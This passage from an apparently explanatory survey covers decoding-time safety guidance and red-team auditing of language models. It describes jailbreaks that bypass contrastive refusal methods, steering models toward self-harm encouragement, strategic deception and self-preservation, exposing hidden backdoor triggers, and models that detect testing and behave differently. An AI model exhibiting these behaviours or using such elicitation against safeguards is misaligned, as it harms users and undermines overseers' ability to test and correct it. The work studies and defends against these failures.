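The picture of the chemicals makes "sure" less likely as the first token, but its largest effects are on the third and fourth tokens. The picture of the pill bottle makes little difference until the third token, because "I am" can begin either a refusal or a compliant reply. In a case like that, a method that guides only the first two tokens, as SafeDecoding does, could stop guiding before the model starts to refuse or comply.

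Liu and colleagues tested SafeCoDe on MSSBench and MOSSBench. MSSBench pairs each question with a safe and an unsafe picture, and includes both conversations and tasks in which the model must decide whether to carry out an action. MOSSBench has 300 harmless requests that look alarming.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations handled correctly | 2.5% → 30.1% | 12.8% → 37.0% |
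| Unsafe actions handled correctly | 1.1% → 72.2% | 11.1% → 35.6% |
| Safe conversations handled correctly | 99.5% → 97.3% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
| Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | 7.3% → 6.0% | 23.7% → 6.3% |

With guidance, both models missed fewer dangers and refused fewer of the MOSSBench requests, though they handled slightly fewer safe conversations correctly. Their scores on tests of general ability stayed close to those of the unguided models. Both models still mishandled more than 60% of the unsafe conversations.

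### When the judgement is wrong

A method that chooses its direction can choose the wrong one and push the model further into error. Liu and colleagues tested judges of different quality with Qwen3-VL-32B. Compared with the same method without a judge, their results are less reassuring than they suggest.

| | MSSBench accuracy | MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 53.4% | 23.7% |
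| Picture contrast, no judge | 56.9% | 6.7% |
| With 3-billion-parameter judge | 55.9% | 14.8% |
| With the same judge after extra training | 60.8% | 10.0% |
| With Qwen3-VL-32B as its own judge | 63.0% | 7.7% |
| With GPT-4o as judge | 65.0% | 6.3% |

The small judge labelled only 58% of MSSBench cases correctly, where guessing would get about half. Liu and colleagues point out that SafeCoDe with this judge still beat the unguided model, but it did worse on both tests than with no judge. In unsafe conversations, the share handled correctly fell from 37% without a judge to 20% with the small one, presumably because the judge classified many dangerous scenes as safe and the program then suppressed the refusal. GPT-4o was the only judge that improved on the judge-free version on both tests.

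AdaCD has no separate judge, so it can fail when the model's own first reaction is wrong. If a jailbreak makes the model begin with "Sure" while the refusing run begins with "I", AdaCD would subtract the refusal pattern and push the model further toward complying. Qi and colleagues were unlikely to detect this because they tested direct harmful requests, which the models refused over 99% of the time anyway. Conversely, if a model refuses a harmless request with full confidence, AdaCD reinforces the refusal.

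Adjusting the strength for each request can help block jailbreaks, at least with a method that changes the model's internal state instead of its logits. Zhao and colleagues' method, AdaSteer, does this by setting the strength from how the model represents the request. It blocked 86% to 92% of the attacks in their tests and kept win rates at 48% or above. But it requires access to the model's internals and a set of example attacks for tuning, and it lowered the share of harmless questions that Qwen2.5 answered from 95% to 91%.

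Nobody appears to have tested any of these contrastive methods on refusals in long conversations, where a user can approach a harmful request gradually and no single message looks dangerous. The methods also appear untested on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Qi and colleagues used Qwen3, which can do this, but switched the feature off. SafeDecoding, SafeCoDe and AdaCD guide only the first two, five or ten tokens, which in a reasoning model start the reasoning rather than the reply. An operator could start the guidance where the reply begins, but by then the reasoning may already have determined whether the model refuses.

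## Guidance toward bad behaviour as a way to audit models

An auditor can use guidance to push a model toward a described bad behaviour and look for failures before the model is released. Ordinary tests seldom reveal these failures, because a model may behave well thousands of times for each time it fails.

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. The chance that 1,000 independent test conversations all go well is

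(1 − p)^1,000

The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 conversations drops to 5% only when the failure rate reaches about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a test with no failures is therefore compatible with up to 3,000 failures per million conversations. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to published safety tests. A model that gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, and for 2,100 prompts the limit is 0.14%. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of 313 prompts would find no failures 73% of the time.

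Simulating real use has a similar limit. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulated deployments can estimate how common a behaviour is, but the estimates become less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much testing a single reply can miss. They asked five chat models 313 plainly harmful questions. They first generated one reply per question by choosing the most likely token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 replies at random. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful reply.

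| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labelled the replies, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the questions. For Olmo, it flagged replies to only 18% of them, so wrong flags can't explain most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models unless the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's replies much less often.

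### Multiplying two predictions

BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool, starts from a description of a behaviour. A language model acting as the auditor invents scenarios, plays the user and scores each conversation for the behaviour. BLOOM draws the tested model's replies in the normal way, so it finds rare behaviour only by luck. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, add guidance to this step. They run the tested model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt, written from the description, that asks for the behaviour. They then add the log-probabilities:

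score = log P(normal) + β × log P(prompted)

Here β is the guidance strength, and β = 0 gives plain BLOOM. Adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities, so a token's weight is P(normal) × P(prompted)^β. The program also removes every token whose probability under the normal model is below 0.01%. This floor is fixed, whereas the plausibility cut-off in contrastive decoding depends on the probability of the most likely token.

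One behaviour they tested, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, is a harmless quirk once found in ChatGPT. In the invented example below, the conversation is about gardening.

| Next token | Normal | Prompted | Tilting, β = 1 | Ordinary guidance, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plants" | 75% | 10% | 43% | 0.001% |
| "creatures" | 24.98% | 40% | 57% | 0.05% |
| "goblins" | 0.02% | 50% | 0.06% | 99.95% |

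Ordinary guidance multiplies a word's probability in the prompted run by the ratio of that probability to the word's probability in the normal run. This ratio is largest for "goblins" because the normal model would hardly ever write it there. Multiplying the two probabilities together instead favours "creatures", which is plausible in both runs and could lead to goblins later. An auditor looking for realistic failures needs text that is plausible in both runs.

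Tilting is equivalent to the usual guidance formula at strength β/(1 + β), with the normal prediction as the baseline, followed by sampling at temperature 1/(1 + β). At β = 1.5, the strength is 0.6 and the temperature is 0.4. Most of the methods that push toward a description go past the prompted prediction, but tilting always stops short of it. Tilting also never divides by a probability, so its target can't break down as the target of constant negative guidance for images does. A very large β still loses the benefit, because the strength approaches 1 and the normal model has little influence beyond the floor.

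### Results on four small models

In the main test, the auditor looked for cases where Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm, using 100 scenarios with three exchanges each. The baseline, best-of-N, used eight normal conversations per scenario. Tilting used five, which took about the same computing time. For each scenario, the researchers kept one conversation, chosen to favour the behaviour without letting the average token probability fall below the baseline's.

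Behaviour presence, the judge's average score as a percentage, was 51.0% for best-of-N and 99.5% for tilting. It was 66.2% when the auditor revised its messages after each conversation without tilting, and 100% for WILT, which combines revision and tilting. When a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same conversations, best-of-N got 44.3% and tilting got 96.0%. The unmodified model gave tokens an average probability of 51.1% in the best-of-N replies and 54.4% in the tilted replies.

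Skapars and Manino also varied how they built the guided prediction, using five conversations per scenario throughout. The geometric mean in the last column is more sensitive to unlikely tokens than an ordinary average.

| Replies drawn from | Behaviour presence | Average token probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 46.8% | 51.4% | 27.8% |
| Prompted model | 99.0% | 41.1% | 13.4% |
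| Prompted model, with floor | 100.0% | 48.3% | 24.2% |
| Tilting, β = 1.5 | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
| Tilting, temperature effect offset | 97.6% | 51.6% | 31.7% |
| Normal model plus a difference between two smaller models | 22.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |

The prompted model already shows the behaviour almost every time, so tilting makes the text more plausible rather than adding more bad behaviour. Some of that plausibility comes from the lower temperature, which favours likely tokens regardless of content. Offsetting the lower temperature returns the average probability to the normal model's level and reduces behaviour presence by only two points. The floor hardly matters once the two predictions are multiplied. Without it, presence was 99.6% and the average probability was 54.9%.

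The method in the last row is the only one that uses subtraction, and it performed worst. This isn't a clean test of multiplication against subtraction, because the difference came from a smaller model in the same family. None of the methods compared here subtracts the normal prediction from the prompted one within a single model.

Across four models and eight behaviours, WILT scored higher than best-of-N in 30 of 32 settings, but the results differed greatly between models. The table shows behaviour presence for best-of-N and then for WILT.

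| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | 60.2% → 79.1% | 65.3% → 70.1% |
| Political bias | 84.3% → 99.1% | 74.5% → 80.4% |
| Reinforcing delusions | 67.4% → 100.0% | 91.0% → 98.9% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 51.0% → 100.0% | 34.6% → 32.2% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 29.9% → 92.6% | 17.1% → 19.1% |
| Strategic deception | 67.6% → 97.2% | 72.6% → 70.4% |
| Self-preservation | 54.9% → 100.0% | 47.4% → 48.2% |
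| Goblins | 11.9% → 96.1% | 11.3% → 12.3% |

The average gain is 42 points on Qwen and about 2 on Gemma. A conversation without the behaviour scores about 10%, so WILT almost never got Gemma to mention goblins. Skapars and Manino suspect that Gemma sometimes refuses even when the system prompt asks for the behaviour, which would leave the guidance little to multiply by. A low score under guidance can therefore mean that the guidance failed, so it doesn't prove that the model is safe. For each behaviour, WILT found several conversations with the maximum score, even on Gemma.

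The right guidance strength, β, depends on both the model and the behaviour. Plotting behaviour presence against token probability for each β gives a trade-off curve. Raising β always increased presence, but its effect on probability varied, and sometimes both rose. When the loss of probability was limited to three points, the best β ranged from 0.5 to 4, the maximum tried, except for two behaviours on Phi-4-mini, where it was 0 (no tilting).

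### What the unmodified model would do

High token probabilities make it plausible that the unmodified model could write the same reply, but they say little about how often it would. A harmful reply may hinge on one unlikely word, after which the rest follows naturally. Take a reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 40%, and replace one of them with a token at 0.01%. The reply becomes 4,000 times less probable, yet the geometric mean falls only from 40% to 36.8%. The floor lets such a token through, and lets through several in the same reply. (Normal sampling also draws very unlikely tokens now and then, so one of them doesn't mark a reply as artificial.)

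A direct check is to keep sampling the unmodified model. For six combinations of model and behaviour, Skapars and Manino took single replies to the same messages and counted how many normal samples it took for the highest-scoring one to match, on average, the score of one tilted sample. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The unmodified models therefore did produce replies with equally high scores for bad behaviour, though picking the highest score from hundreds of replies also gives the judge more chances to overrate one.

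Scores under tilting poorly predicted how often the behaviours appeared in normal sampling. On Qwen, tilting raised political bias by 48 points and encouragement of self-harm by 44, but matching the tilted scores took 63 normal samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm. The bad replies that eventually turned up in normal sampling differed from the tilted ones, and tilting had not made them especially probable, so guidance had missed some bad replies.

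This matters when auditors compare models. Qwen looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on delusions, self-harm and medical advice under best-of-N, but the two looked about equally unsafe under WILT. Skapars and Manino reasonably take the WILT result as closer to the models' true worst case. But users interact with the unmodified model, so the difference in frequency that best-of-N detected may matter more to them.

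The scenarios are another weak point because an auditor model generates them, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. All four tested models are small, so the results don't show how guidance would work on a frontier model.

Developers can still use the conversations as examples without knowing the exact failure rate. They can study what triggers the behaviour, train the model against it, or improve a monitor.

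### Amplifying what training changed

WILT can only look for behaviours that someone has thought to describe. Comparing a model before and after training avoids this. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, Aranguri and McGrath compute

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

in logits. This is classifier-free guidance at strength 1 + α, with the earlier model as the baseline and the effect of training in place of a prompt. Anything that training made slightly more likely becomes much more likely, whether or not anyone expected it.

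| What training added | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice data, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| The first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden trigger for a hostile phrase | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

For the medical data, the rates are for harmful replies to an unrelated question about a marriage. The judge seems to apply the "harmful" label too readily in places, since one published reply with that label only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. In the last test, the prompts did not contain the trigger, so amplification exposed the phrase without anyone knowing what triggers it.

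Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but would overestimate how common they are. In the reinforcement learning test, setting α to 20 multiplied the change from 5% of the run by 21, which roughly equals the change from the whole run if changes add up evenly. The amplified model complied with a harmful request once in 25 attempts and the fully trained model once in 100, so the amplified rate was roughly four times too high as a forecast.

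Amplification can also miss a behaviour. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out that a behaviour's typical words may still be so unlikely after training that the strength needed to produce them would make the text incoherent. Their program instead runs both models over ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose logits training raised most often. On models with planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases. Because the program generates no text, it gives an auditor clues but no examples of the model misbehaving.

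The same formula with its sign reversed can reduce a behaviour. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) used it to steer protein-generating models away from toxins and checked whether quality suffered. A measure similar to FID, comparing generated proteins with natural ones, hardly changed or improved slightly for all four groups of organisms. They also used pLDDT, a structure predictor's confidence in a protein's shape, from 0 to 100. It changed by less than 2 points for three groups but fell by 6.95 for lizards, snakes and their relatives, which the researchers link to steering too hard. No one made the proteins in a laboratory, so these results are predictions about quality.

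The same formula badly hurt fluency when Liu and colleagues subtracted an anti-expert alone. The protein models probably didn't have this problem because both were trained on the same group of organisms, so the features of that group cancelled out.

### Turning amplified failures into rates

An amplified failure can still contribute to an honest estimate if the auditor corrects for the amplification. The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each failure by

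P(unmodified model) / P(amplified model)

Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1% under the amplified model and one in a million under the unmodified one. Each occurrence in samples from the amplified model counts as 0.0001 of a failure, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. If the reply appears 10 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches its probability under the unmodified model.

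Angell and colleagues applied this to models that they had made less safe by shifting their internal activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Each estimate applies only to one exact prompt. When another model reworded each harmful question in 25 ways that kept its meaning and weren't designed to trick the tested model, some rates changed by orders of magnitude, and Phi-4's estimated rate for one question rose from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast over many prompts therefore has to include the dangerous wordings. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that a common method of extrapolating from a test set usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare type of prompt with a high failure rate.

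Importance sampling can also miss a rare type of reply. In an example that a reader posted under Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), a model calls users "numbskull" in one reply per million and "buffoon" in ten per million. Its less safe version says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. An auditor who samples the less safe version would estimate one insult per million replies, when the true rate is 11 per million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They warn that optimising for failures can make it worse by concentrating on the few forms that are easiest to find.

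Pernice and Aranguri estimate a model's failure rate without reweighting. They blend the model's logits with those of a less safe version, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extrapolate to the original model. This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the blend weight, which they observed but can't guarantee.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reduce the compute needed for the extrapolation. They start with two versions of a model, one from before and one from after further training that made a failure rarer.

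1. They reverse the change between the two versions and keep going past the earlier one until failures are common.
2. They choose a strength at which the logarithm of the failure rate should still be rising steadily. To find it, they measure how far the predictions have moved, which doesn't require checking any output for failures.
3. They generate 1,024 outputs at that strength and count the failures. The token probabilities of the failed outputs also show how quickly failures become more likely as the strength rises, so a single batch gives both a rate and a slope.

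In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. An output failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. One step is the distance between the earlier and later models. At 4.5 steps past the earlier model, on the side away from the later one, 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed, or 12%. The later model is 5.5 steps from that point. If each step multiplied the failure rate by 4.5 (an invented figure), the later model would fail about 3,900 times less often, or about three times in 100,000. Small errors in this multiplier compound over 5.5 steps, so using 5 instead of 4.5 would make the estimate too low by a factor of 1.8.

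Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, some of which took 100,000 outputs. They found that 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The next table shows seven of the harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal. Overlap is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified batch.

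| Failures per 100,000, direct count | Extrapolated estimate | Importance sampling | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |
| 810 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 100% |

Importance sampling is a better choice than extrapolation when the amplified batch contains the right failures. When it doesn't, the estimate can be almost 80 times too low or 11 times too high. Extrapolation avoids the largest errors, but its estimate was still eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. An auditor can't calculate in advance how well the batch covers the right failures, because doing so requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

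Some of the accuracy at low overlap looks like luck. The cases with 8 and 10 failures per 100,000 come from the same task, converting a data file to another format. All the directly counted failures there used the safe way of loading the file but mishandled an error, so they failed the security test without showing a real vulnerability. At 10 per 100,000, the amplified batch contained none of those programs, yet the extrapolated rate, calculated from other failures, was only 14% off. The direct count is also based on just five failures.

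Stronger guidance doesn't make the estimates more accurate. On the short code tests, amplifying by one step more than the method recommends left only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates within a factor of three. Importance sampling tolerated larger shifts, but at three steps more than recommended it underestimated one rate by a factor of 283, because the output that should have supplied nearly all of that estimate never appeared in the sample.

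The 41 comparisons also include only failures that direct sampling had found at least five times. Eight other rates in the short code tests had no failures, so the estimates for them can't be checked. All the evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code that a program checked for failures, which is much more clear-cut than judging whether a reply encourages self-harm.

Skapars and Manino don't estimate failure rates from tilted conversations. An auditor could try to do so with importance sampling, since both sets of probabilities are available, but would have to remove the floor. The floor prevents the tilted model from writing any reply that contains a token with a probability below 0.01%, and normal replies often contain one. With the floor in place, the estimate would leave out every failure that contains such a token and come out too low.
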